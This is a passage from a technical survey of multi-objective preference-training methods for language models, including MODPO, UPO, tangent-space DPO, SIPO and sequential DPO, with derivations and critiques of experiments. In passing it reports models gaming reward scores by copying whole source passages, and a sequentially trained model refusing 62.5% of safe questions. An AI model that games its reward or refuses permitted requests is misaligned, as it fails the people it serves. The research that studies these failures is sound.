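The first operation averages probabilities and the second averages leads. The logistic function flattens large leads (doubling a lead of 3 adds less than 5 points to the chance of winning), so the two averages can be far apart:

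| A's lead on each dimension | Weights | m from adding losses | m from adding rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.51 | +1.50 |
| +8, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.24 | +3.00 |
| +6, −2 | 0.3, 0.7 | −0.48 | +0.40 |

In the last row, the two operations favour different responses. Adding losses works like a weighted vote. The second dimension has 70% of the weight and usually favours B, while A's lead on the first dimension counts for at most 30%, however large it is. Adding rewards lets a large enough lead on one dimension make up for a deficit on the other.

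The first two rows show another problem with adding losses. Suppose A leads B by +4 and −1, and B leads a third response, C, by the same amounts. A then leads C by +8 and −2. The ideal values of m are 0.51 for A over B, 0.51 for B over C, and 0.24 for A over C. But implicit rewards add up, so the first two values force the third to be 1.03. No model can match all three ideal values, so training produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Adding rewards instead gives consistent values of 1.5, 1.5 and 3.0.

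There is a further way to see what adding rewards does. If π_k is the best model for dimension k alone, the best model for the weighted sum of rewards is

$$\pi_{w}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, so a response that one of the single-dimension models almost never generates will stay rare in the combined model.

Adding losses can still be reasonable because it needs only a label for each dimension. Adding rewards requires scores with meaningful magnitudes, and the scale of each rubric then acts as a weight, as with MINT.

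### Deriving multi-objective DPO

Zhou et al. (2023) introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains on the weighted sum of rewards without reinforcement learning. The developer needs preference pairs for one dimension, k, and a reward model for each of the others. The derivation closely follows DPO's.

1. Start from the best model for the weighted sum of rewards. As in DPO, one can turn its formula round so that the reward is on one side:

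$$\sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

2. Solve for the reward on dimension k, because the available labels depend on that dimension alone:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, r_j(x,y)\Big)$$

3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model for those labels. Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let Δr_j be the chosen response's lead on dimension j. The logit is then

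$$\text{logit} = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\,h \;-\; \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\Delta r_j$$

4. The loss is −log σ(logit), averaged over the pairs for dimension k.

When w_k is 1, all the other weights are 0, so the second term disappears and leaves the DPO loss. Otherwise, the developer first trains the other dimensions' reward models once, or downloads them, and then trains one language model for each weight vector. The loss takes two more lines of code than DPO.

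To see what the extra term does, take β = 0.1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and a pair for which h has reached 2.0. The first term is 0.1/0.5 × 2.0 = 0.4. The second depends on how the chosen response does on the dimension that the label ignored:

| Chosen response on the other dimension | Logit | Factor on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Worse by 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Better by 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.65 |

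The push toward the chosen response is more than three times as strong in the last row as in the first. The logit predicts the label on dimension k, and it is higher when the chosen response is worse on the other dimension. If the model already favours a response despite that weakness, the implied lead on dimension k must be large. The model therefore already predicts the label well, and training on it changes little.

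The target values of h lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the chosen response's true lead on dimension k is 1.0. If the response is worse by 1.0 on the other dimension, the weighted rewards cancel and h should be 0, so a value of 2.0 is too high. If it is better by 1.0, the weighted total is 1.0 and h should be 1.0/0.1 = 10, so a value of 2.0 is far too low.

The effect gets much stronger when the labelled dimension has little weight. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the same pair has a logit of 11 in the worse case and −7 in the better one. The factors are about 0.00002 and 0.999, so the conflicting pair contributes almost nothing, and the model learns almost entirely from pairs in which the two dimensions agree. The gradient is also multiplied by β/w_k, which rises from 0.2 to 1.0, so the same learning rate can have rather different effects at the two ends of a sweep over weights.

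The formula breaks down when the labelled dimension has a weight of exactly 0. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues handled this case by training the other dimension's reward model with DPO. A DPO-trained model is a language model that also provides rewards, so it can serve as the model for a weight of 0.

### How well MODPO did

The first experiments used the original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and LLaMA models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. But they are still one of the few direct comparisons of the two operations.

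For safety, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at six weightings. In one version of the experiment, two public reward models relabelled all the pairs and later scored the results, which gave the researchers a known right answer to test against. They compared MODPO with four alternatives:

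- multi-objective RLHF, which optimizes the same weighted reward by reinforcement learning
- a weighted sum of DPO losses
- "DPO soups", which train one DPO model per dimension and average their parameters
- sampling up to 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest weighted reward.

MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's at both values of β tested, 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is harmless and easy to learn by trial and error. MODPO's advantage was clearer at the higher β, but its models had also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

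MODPO beat both the weighted sum of losses and the soups at both settings. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute its advantage over the weighted sum of losses to training in stages, so that the model doesn't have to learn two objectives from two noisy sets of labels at once. Another possible reason, based on the formulas, is that the researchers scored every model on its rewards, and only MODPO and RLHF optimize the weighted sum of rewards. The weighted sum of losses has a different optimum, so it would probably have done worse even with perfect labels.

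The comparison using the original human labels covered only MODPO and RLHF. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but an older model judged helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy did not allow the prompts. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

The second task was to write long answers to questions from a passage of Wikipedia text. The pairs recorded overall preference, and public reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO had a better front than RLHF for all three. The lead was smallest for completeness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the other two reward models give only +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, which makes reinforcement learning noisier. The reward models used in training also scored the results, so these fronts measure how well each method raised those scores. Some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness learned to copy whole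 passages from the source, which avoids errors and omissions but makes a poor answer.

The saving in computation is easier to trust. On the safety task, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On the long-answer task, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with RLHF. MODPO still needs a new training run for each new weight vector.

### Offsetting length

The extra term in MODPO does not have to come from a preference dimension. Zhou and colleagues prove that subtracting any function of the prompt and response from the implicit reward does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Several other methods also subtract such a function.

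Length-regularized DPO, from Park and colleagues' *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), uses it to counter a dimension that the developer doesn't want. The pairs may favour long responses, so the developer sets the goal as the reward minus a penalty α for every token. With |y| for the number of tokens, the same steps as before give

$$\text{logit} = \beta h + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

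The sign is positive because length now helps to explain the label. Suppose β is 0.1, h is 2.0 and α is 0.005. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the logit rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the factor on the gradient falls from 0.45 to 0.33. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the logit is −0.3 and the factor is 0.57. The model therefore learns more from a pair in which the shorter response won, because a longer response may have won on length.

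The penalty uses token counts, so it needs no reward model, but α must be chosen carefully. At the optimum, the penalty multiplies a response's probability by e^(−α/β) for each token, before normalization. In this example, 100 extra tokens reduce that probability by a factor of e^5, or about 148, which an improvement in quality has to offset. The penalty also treats padding and necessary explanation alike. It applies the same trade-off between tokens and reward to every prompt, so a developer who wants detailed proofs and brief greetings would have to vary α by prompt.

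DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, has the same structure but a different purpose. It subtracts an amount that grows with how much better the chosen response is, so the model must separate the two responses more when the preference is stronger. If a developer measured that difference on one dimension, the offset would be largest for pairs that differ most on that dimension, but unlike MODPO it would not account for the other dimensions.

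| Method | Logit | What the extra term needs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βh | Nothing |
| MODPO | (βh − other dimensions' weighted lead)/w_k | A reward model for each other dimension |
| Length-regularized DPO | βh + α × extra length | A token count |
| DPO with an offset | βh − offset | A score for how much better the chosen response is |

### Goals that the pairs do not express

All these methods start from a pair with a winner, and Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, argue that this is a serious weakness when the label and the other dimensions conflict. In MODPO's gradient, the extra term changes only the size of the push toward the chosen response. The push weakens as the chosen response gets worse on the other dimensions, but training on that pair never favours the rejected one. In the equal-weight example, if the chosen response were worse by 10, the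 logit would be 10.4 and the factor about 0.00003. A developer who cares a lot about the other dimension would want the model to move toward the rejected response, but it barely moves.

This is true of any single pair, but the theory behind MODPO doesn't rely on single pairs. Take the conflicting pair from the first row of the worked example, with a true lead of 1.0 on the labelled dimension. Annotators would pick the leading response 73% of the time and the other 27%. A label for the leading response pushes with a factor of 0.20, and a label for the other pushes with a factor of 0.80. On average, the minority labels outweigh the majority (0.27 × 0.80 > 0.73 × 0.20), so they move the model in the right direction.

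Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the corrections have to come from similar pairs that were labeled the opposite way. If a very consistent judge model produces the labels, there may be few such pairs, and Badrinath and colleagues' objection is then serious.

An appendix to the MODPO paper describes a possible way around this. The developer labels pairs at random and puts all the dimensions into the extra term. The labels then carry no information, and the loss reaches its minimum when βh equals the weighted lead in reward. If A leads B by 2.0 and the model has no preference yet, a label for A pushes the model toward A with a factor of 0.88, and a label for B pushes it toward B with a factor of 0.12, so on average the model moves toward A. The drawback is that the result depends entirely on the reward models. Zhou and colleagues used this version to combine relevance, factuality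 and completeness, none of which came with preference pairs.

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) takes a more direct route. Badrinath and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, wanted to add a designer's goals that users' choices may not reflect, such as a reading level suitable for schoolchildren. They keep an ordinary preference objective and add a second term that the model also tries to maximise:

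$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big(e^{\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Here A(x, y) is the designer's reward for a response minus the reward that a small added network predicts for that prompt. The term trains the model to imitate both chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, with more weight on the better ones. If α/β is 2, a response that scores 0.5 above the prediction has a weight of 2.7, and one that scores 0.5 below has a weight of 0.37. The term can therefore raise the probability of a rejected response that is easy to read. The addition takes about ten lines of code and at most 0.4% of the training time.

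UPO's derivation begins with a weighted reward, but the method trains on a sum of two objectives. Each objective has its own optimum, and γ sets the compromise between them. In this respect, UPO is closer to adding losses than to MODPO.

The main experiment used five models of 1.4 to 13 billion parameters and a mixture of general preference datasets. One designer goal was simple language, with full reward at or below fourth-grade level and none at ninth grade or above. The other was safety, according to a classifier for toxicity, insults, threats and similar content. Safety had 95% of the weight. UPO used KTO for its preference objective, a loss that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Averages across the five models were:

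| Method | Wins against the dataset's chosen response (%) | Safety violations (%) | Readability reward | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 29.4 | 36.2 | 0.49 | 7.60 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 50.2 | 0.31 | 8.68 |
| MODPO | 22.1 | 46.8 | 0.32 | 8.71 |
| KTO | 20.2 | 45.7 | 0.27 | 9.09 |
| UPO | 32.3 | 28.2 | 0.51 | 7.46 |

(GPT-4 judged the first column. The safety column covers the most unsafe tenth of the prompts, and counts how often a response was worse than the dataset's chosen one in some category of harm.)

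MODPO did hardly better than DPO on the goals it was supposed to add. It did much better in Zhou and colleagues' own tests, and the data probably explain much of the difference. Fewer than 5% of the training responses here were unsafe, so the extra term was usually close to zero. Where it did apply, it often opposed the label, since the chosen response was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs and less safe in 22.2%. Zhou and colleagues used BeaverTails, which had many provocative prompts and labels for both dimensions. The two experiments suggest that MODPO can balance dimensions on which the responses differ, but is poor at adding a goal that is relevant to few of the pairs.

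UPO's advantage also needs careful interpretation. In much of the table, preference training made the models worse than they were after supervised fine-tuning, and UPO restored their performance. With DPO and KTO, the smaller models often gave rambling responses, five to ten times as long as the fine-tuned models'. On the two larger LLaMA models, MODPO won 33.9% and 38.8% of comparisons, against 44.8% and 44.4% for UPO, a smaller gap than the overall averages suggest.

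The designer's reward may not explain UPO's gain in readability. Readability had only 5% of the weight in that reward, so with α at 0.5, as in the main runs, and β at 0.1, the difference between the simplest and the most difficult response changes a response's weight in the loss by at most 28%. That is small next to the rise in the readability reward from 0.27 with KTO alone to 0.51 with UPO. More likely, the added term mostly trains the model to imitate the dataset, which keeps it near its fine-tuned starting point, where the readability reward was already 0.49. The main results don't include a run with the same term and a constant reward, which would settle the question. The safety results are better evidence for the method, since UPO's violation rate was 8 points below the fine-tuned models', well outside the reported margins of about 2 points.

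### Weights that can change after training

With MODPO, length-regularized DPO or UPO, the developer fixes the weights before training starts. Someone who later wants a slightly briefer model has to train another one. To avoid this, a method has to let people set the weights after training, either in the model's input or by adjusting its parameters.

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced directional preference alignment in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024). According to Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, a reward model scores each response separately on every dimension, and the user's weights combine those scores into one total. During training, the language model receives a set of weights as input along with each prompt, and it learns by imitating the sampled responses that score highest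 under those weights. A user can then move one model along the Pareto front by supplying different weights. It is one of the methods that add rewards, but it uses fine-tuning on selected responses instead of the DPO loss.

#### Lambda-weighted listwise DPO

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment*, aim for the same flexibility with a DPO loss. Their method compares a list of responses instead of a pair. The model's implicit rewards define a probability for each response in the list, and each dimension k has its own target distribution p_k over the same responses. A weight vector λ mixes the targets:

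$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\sum_i \Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(y_i \mid x)\Big) \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

Moving the sum over k to the front turns this into a weighted sum of losses, one per dimension. With two responses, this is the same as the first operation from the start of this section.

Targeted Preference Learning allows λ to vary at random during training so that the model learns to handle any weighting, but under the paper's formulas this produces one model with one fixed compromise between the dimensions. The language model never receives λ as an input, so it cannot respond to a new value. The loss is also linear in λ, so the expected loss depends only on λ's average. If λ is uniform over all weight vectors for m dimensions, each λ_k averages 1/m, and the expected loss is the same as with equal weights throughout. The formulas therefore do not support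 the paper's claim that changing λ after training adjusts the model without retraining.

The experiments are still useful as a test of equal weights against single dimensions. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's four ratings and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.444 |
| Listwise, helpfulness only | 0.4593 |
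| Listwise, honesty only | 0.4598 |
| Listwise, instruction following only | 0.4543 |
| Listwise, truthfulness only | 0.4548 |
| Listwise, equal weights | 0.4612 |

Equal weights beat the best single dimension by only 0.0014, which is too little to mean much. All four single-dimension models beat standard DPO by at least a point, so most of the 1.7-point gain probably comes from the list format or other differences between the two losses, not from combining dimensions. Targeting also didn't produce the expected specialists, since the helpfulness model scored best on TruthfulQA.

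On Qwen-1.8B-Chat the average gain was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from a school arithmetic test, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 15.5%. The 0.8% score suggests that something went wrong in the DPO run. The TruthfulQA score fell from 0.366 to 0.312.

#### Tangent-space DPO

Erdogan's own method adjusts the parameters. A developer could train one DPO model for helpfulness and another for brevity, subtract the original parameters from each, and add the two differences back in any proportion:

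$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda_1\tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2\tau_{\text{verb}}$$

This resembles the soups from the MODPO experiments. The trouble is that a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so the effects of two updates need not add up when the updates do. Tangent-space DPO trains each update on a linear approximation of the network around its starting point:

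$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\tau$$

The matrix J(x) measures how much each output changes for a small change in each parameter. In the approximation, the effects of different updates add exactly. If f gives the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, mixing two updates with weights that sum to 1 produces a geometric mean of the two models' next-token distributions. The mixture therefore approximates, token by token, the best model for a weighted sum of rewards.

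Erdogan tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs for helpfulness and 6,000 HelpSteer2 pairs for verbosity. A separate reward model scored the answers to 100 prompts. The results below are from a sweep that held the helpfulness update at full strength. They list helpfulness first and verbosity second, and lower verbosity is better.

| Weight on the verbosity update | Ordinary DPO updates | Tangent-space updates |
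|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3 / 49.5 | 51.8 / 55.1 |
| 1 | 50.9 / 50.1 | 56.6 / 59.7 |
| 2 | 39.2 / 24.4 | 55.8 / 51.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 37.1 |
| 5 | 33.1 / 10.0 | 44.7 / 20.6 |

With ordinary updates, helpfulness drops sharply between weights of 1 and 2. The tangent-space models change more gradually and keep more helpfulness at a given verbosity. At a weight of 4.5, their verbosity is 24.3, almost the same as with ordinary updates at a weight of 2, but their helpfulness is 46.6, compared with 39.2 for ordinary updates.

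That advantage fits the theory, but the measurements are inconsistent. Each sweep included the setting with only the helpfulness update. In that setting, ordinary DPO scores 31.5 on helpfulness in one sweep, 50.5 in another and 51.3 in the third. For tangent-space DPO, the score with both updates at full strength is either 51.7 or 56.6. The models generate text without random sampling, so repeated settings should agree, but the gaps between repeats are about as large as the gaps between methods.

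The verbosity update may not reliably control verbosity. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 made the tangent-space model more verbose, and only larger weights reduced verbosity. No model from either method gave the preferred response the higher average probability on more than half of the held-out verbosity pairs. Erdogan acknowledges that firm conclusions would require tests with larger models, more datasets and more than two dimensions.

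The paper also calls one of its baselines "scalarized DPO", which suggests a weighted reward, but training that baseline on the two combined datasets adds their losses instead. A comparison with MODPO would have been more relevant, since MODPO and the paper's method both aim at the weighted sum of rewards.

#### Choosing which weightings to train on

When the weights go into the prompt, the developer has to decide which weights to train the model on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, show that no fixed choice works for every combination of dimensions. They first trained models with weightings concentrated around an even split. This produced a good front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness. They recovered it by training mostly on lopsided weightings.

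MAESTRO adjusts the mixture of weightings during training. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The model writes a response, separate reward models score it, and PPO trains the model to increase the weighted sum of the scores. Meanwhile, a second procedure shifts the distribution of weightings toward those on which the model currently earns the lowest weighted reward, so that it trains on them more often.

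On HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and a summarization task, with up to three dimensions, MAESTRO had the best Pareto front in most cases. The largest gains were at weightings that a fixed distribution had left undertrained. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as the fastest alternative and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each weighting.

However, a low weighted reward is an imperfect sign that the model needs more practice with that weighting. Some dimensions may be hard to score well on, and the paper's training objective doesn't subtract the best score a model could have reached. If humour rewards stay low whatever the model does, the procedure could keep training it on humour.

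MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning, but the choice of which weightings to train on matters for DPO too. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method, MO-ODPO, that also puts the weights in the prompt and trains with DPO on pairs of the model's own responses. Its developers had to search for a suitable distribution of weightings for each task, because some distributions made the model give much the same answers whatever weights it received.

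## Training on dimensions that conflict

A model can get worse on a dimension during training even if that dimension has a positive weight. Each training step moves the model's parameters in a single direction, which combines the gradients of all the dimensions. If two gradients partly oppose each other, which researchers call gradient conflict, a step that improves one dimension can worsen the other.

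### How a weighted sum can harm a dimension

Imagine a model with only two parameters. Truthfulness improves fastest when they move in the direction (1, 0), and brevity improves fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). For a small step, the change in each dimension is proportional to the dot product of the step and that dimension's direction. Weighted sums of the two directions give:

| Weights (truthfulness, brevity) | Step | Change in truthfulness | Change in brevity |
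|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.10, 0.30) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | (0.28, 0.24) | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | (0.46, 0.18) | +0.46 | −0.26 |

In the last row, brevity has a weight of 0.3, but the step makes it worse: 0.46 × (−0.8) + 0.18 × 0.6 = −0.26. Both dimensions improve only if the weight on truthfulness is between 0.44 and 0.56. The range is this narrow because the cosine of the angle between the two directions is −0.8. If it were −0.1, any weight from about 0.09 to 0.91 would improve both.

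The lengths of the gradients also affect the step. If the truthfulness gradient were twice as long, equal weights would give a step of (0.6, 0.3), which would change brevity by −0.30.

In DPO, a conflicting pair produces exactly opposite gradients for its two dimensions, because one label raises response A relative to B and the other does the reverse. No step can improve both losses on that pair. A whole dataset usually leaves some room, since the dimensions agree on other pairs. For a rough estimate, suppose that the gradients from different pairs are equally long and at right angles to each other. If a share c of the pairs conflict, the cosine between the two dimensions' gradients at the first step is 1 − 2c. An equally weighted step then improves each dimension by 1 − c times as much as a step on that dimension alone:

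| Conflicting pairs | Cosine | Improvement in each dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The two-parameter example therefore corresponds to a dataset in which 90% of pairs conflict.

### Varying the share of conflicting pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested these four shares on real models in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. They drew training sets of equal size from HelpSteer, with correctness and verbosity as the dimensions, and from BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness. More detail counted as better on verbosity. They trained Alpaca-7B at several weightings with two methods, MODPO and DPO soups.

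The Pareto front moved down as the share of conflicting pairs rose, for both methods and both datasets. The losses were larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, the front fell close to the model's scores before preference training. A fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern on BeaverTails.

The result for DPO soups fits the rough estimate, even though the method trains a separate model on each dimension and never combines their gradients. If the two models learn opposite preferences from 90% of the same pairs, averaging their parameters cancels most of what they learned.

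Contradictory labels may not explain the whole drop. In a pair without a conflict, the chosen response is better on both dimensions, so the sets with fewer conflicts also contained more responses worth imitating. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that better chosen responses would help on their own. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the drop, but the quality of the chosen responses still could.

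Removing conflicts also reduced the weights' effect on the trained models, so developers had a narrower range of trade-offs to choose from. This is expected because, without conflicts, the labels for the two dimensions are identical, and DPO soups averages two models trained on the same data. Removing conflicts would also mean discarding a lot of data in some cases. Li and colleagues found conflicts in 53.8% of BeaverTails pairs, and in 11.9% of HelpSteer pairs with three dimensions and 17.9% with five.

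### Generating a response that is better on both

Their remedy, SIPO, keeps the conflicting pairs but adds a third response. If A is more helpful and B is safer, the method looks for a response C that beats A and B on both dimensions. Preferring C to either of them then creates no conflict. It works as follows:

1. Train one DPO model for each dimension.
2. Generate new responses to the prompts with conflicting pairs by combining the models' next-token scores at six different weightings, a technique called MOD.
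3. Have the models review each new response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a rewrite only if its implicit reward is higher than that of both original responses, according to each model and to mixtures of them.
5. Continue DPO training on pairs that prefer the new response to each of the originals.

This produced 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs and 369 from 582 HelpSteer pairs. The filter mattered more than the rewriting, because replacing the filter with random selection lowered the front more than skipping the rewriting did.

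The filter relied on the models' own implicit rewards, so Li and colleagues also checked the new responses with separate reward models. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored 6% higher than the originals for correctness and 27% higher for verbosity. On BeaverTails, they were much safer, but their average helpfulness was 12% below that of the more helpful originals. Many of them were therefore probably compromises between A and B rather than improvements on both.

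SIPO still had the best Pareto front on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the paper reports average gains of 2.1 points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness over the baselines. Some of SIPO's lead over MODPO comes from how the final models generate text, because SIPO uses MOD at that stage too, and MOD alone beat every DPO-based baseline. But SIPO also beat MOD, and applying SIPO to DPO soups improved them.

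The most useful control replaced the conflicting pairs with pairs that had no conflict. SIPO then did no better than MOD and sometimes did worse. If the gains had come only from training on better responses, at least some of them should have remained.

### Training one dimension after another

Developers can also train on one dimension at a time, starting each round from the model that the previous round produced. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add constraints to protect the earlier dimensions. In round n, the objective is

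$$\max_{\pi_n}\; \mathbb{E}(R_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{n-1}) \le H_0, \quad \mathbb{E}(R_i) \ge H_i \;\text{ for all } i < n$$

Here R_i is the reward on dimension i and H_i is the level it must not fall below. The first round is ordinary DPO. For the second, the same steps as in DPO's derivation give the logit

$$\text{logit} = \beta h - \alpha\,\Delta \hat r_1$$

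where h has the same meaning as for MODPO, with the first-round model as the reference, and Δr̂₁ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward from the first round. This has the same form as MODPO's logit, but the first round supplies the other dimension's reward, so the method, SPO, needs no separate reward model. Here too, the model learns less from a pair if the chosen response was worse on the first dimension.

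In the main experiments, the developer chooses a fixed α. SPO therefore penalizes losses on earlier dimensions but doesn't guarantee any particular level of performance on them. The paper also proposes adjusting α during training to keep the reward near a threshold.

In theory, the penalty should hardly be necessary. The ideal model after the second round is

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{(\alpha R_1 + R_2)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{((1+\alpha)R_1 + R_2)/\beta}$$

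Even with α at 0, which is plain DPO in sequence, the first dimension keeps its full weight, and training the dimensions in the opposite order would give the same model. Real training doesn't get close to this ideal. Lou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, with these results on separate reward models:

| α | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
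|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.05 had far more effect than any later increase, although in the formula it raises the weight on helpfulness only from 1 to 1.05. With β at 0.1, even a difference of 100 between the first-round log-ratios would directly shift the logit by only 0.5.

The test used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF modified to include harmless but unhelpful refusals, which made forgetting unusually easy. After one epoch on harmlessness, the model trained with plain sequential DPO refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions, while the model trained with SPO refused none. GPT-4 preferred the SPO model's answers to the DPO model's 78.0% of the time on AlpacaEval, which tested helpfulness, but 40.5% of the time on safety questions.

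On the unmodified data, with harmlessness first, SPO won 56.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 76.2% on the safety questions. The constraint preserved harmlessness without visibly reducing performance on the second dimension.

Another experiment shows that a model can lose earlier preferences even when dimensions don't conflict. Lou and colleagues made up four dimensions, each defined by a preference for responses that contained a particular marker. A response could contain all four. After training on each dimension in turn, the model trained with plain sequential DPO produced the last marker in 99.7% of responses and the first in 10.7%, but never all four together. The model trained with SPO produced all four in 50.3%. No label had opposed an earlier marker, so the loss must have come from parameter drift during later rounds.

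The difference was much smaller with four real dimensions from HelpSteer2. SPO won 55% to 58% of comparisons against plain sequential DPO on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 49.4% on verbosity, the last dimension in the sequence.

### When order matters

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied sequential DPO without constraints. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two dimensions from each of four datasets, in both orders, using small added weight matrices called LoRA adapters. After each stage, they measured the margin on both dimensions. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over held-out pairs. They computed it relative to the original model at both stages, so the original model's margin is zero.

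Here is the margin on the first dimension before and after training on the second, for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.93 | 0.71 | −24% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.23 | −69% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | −7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | −22% |
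| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.07 | 16.93 | +20% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.62 | 1.23 | +98% |

The fourth dataset, UltraFeedback, provided an example of compatible dimensions, instruction following and honesty. Across all four datasets, the study found partial loss, stability and positive transfer, in which later training improves the earlier dimension. It also found redistribution, in which some pairs lost margin and others gained it, so the average hid much of the change.

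Helpfulness and harmlessness interfered with each other on HH-RLHF but not on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data alone improved the model's margin on 41% of harmlessness pairs, where no change would give 50%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 73.5%. So whether two dimensions conflict depends on the prompts and labels as much as on the dimensions' names.

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness before helpfulness gave higher final margins for both harmlessness (0.71 against 0.61) and helpfulness (0.28 against 0.23) than the reverse order. On HelpSteer2, training on verbosity before coherence gave the same final margin for verbosity and a higher one for coherence (1.02 against 0.72). On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on harmlessness first gave a higher final margin for helpfulness (1.58 against 1.23).

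In all three cases, the better order began with the dimension that produced the larger margin when trained alone. Training on a weak signal seems to undo less of what the model learned from a strong one than the reverse. This pattern comes from three datasets and one model. On HelpSteer2, it holds for margins but not for accuracy, where each dimension did better when trained last. Starting with the larger-margin dimension is still a reasonable default when a developer has no other basis for choosing an order. Order matters most when the dimensions interfere with each other and one has a much weaker signal, and least when training on either one improves both.

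Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether gradient conflict causes the forgetting. During the second stage, the gradients on the new and old dimensions were nearly at right angles in all four settings, so direct opposition explains little of the forgetting. They measured only the adapters' gradients and call the evidence suggestive. Small opposing components could also accumulate over many steps.

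Gradients can be nearly perpendicular even when many pairs conflict. By the estimate above, a dataset in which half the pairs conflict would have a cosine of about zero. Li and colleagues found conflicts in 54% of their BeaverTails pairs, which came from an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF seem to disagree with those of SPO, which clearly beat plain sequential DPO on safety when both were used to train for harmlessness and then helpfulness. One reason may be that Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge generated answers, while Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses. A model can rank those pairs correctly and still write something unsafe. The starting models also differed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already had extensive preference training.

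### Setting floors instead of weights

A developer may not know what weight safety should have but still know how much safety is enough. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO), by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), turns that into an objective. It maximizes one primary dimension and sets a floor for each of the others:

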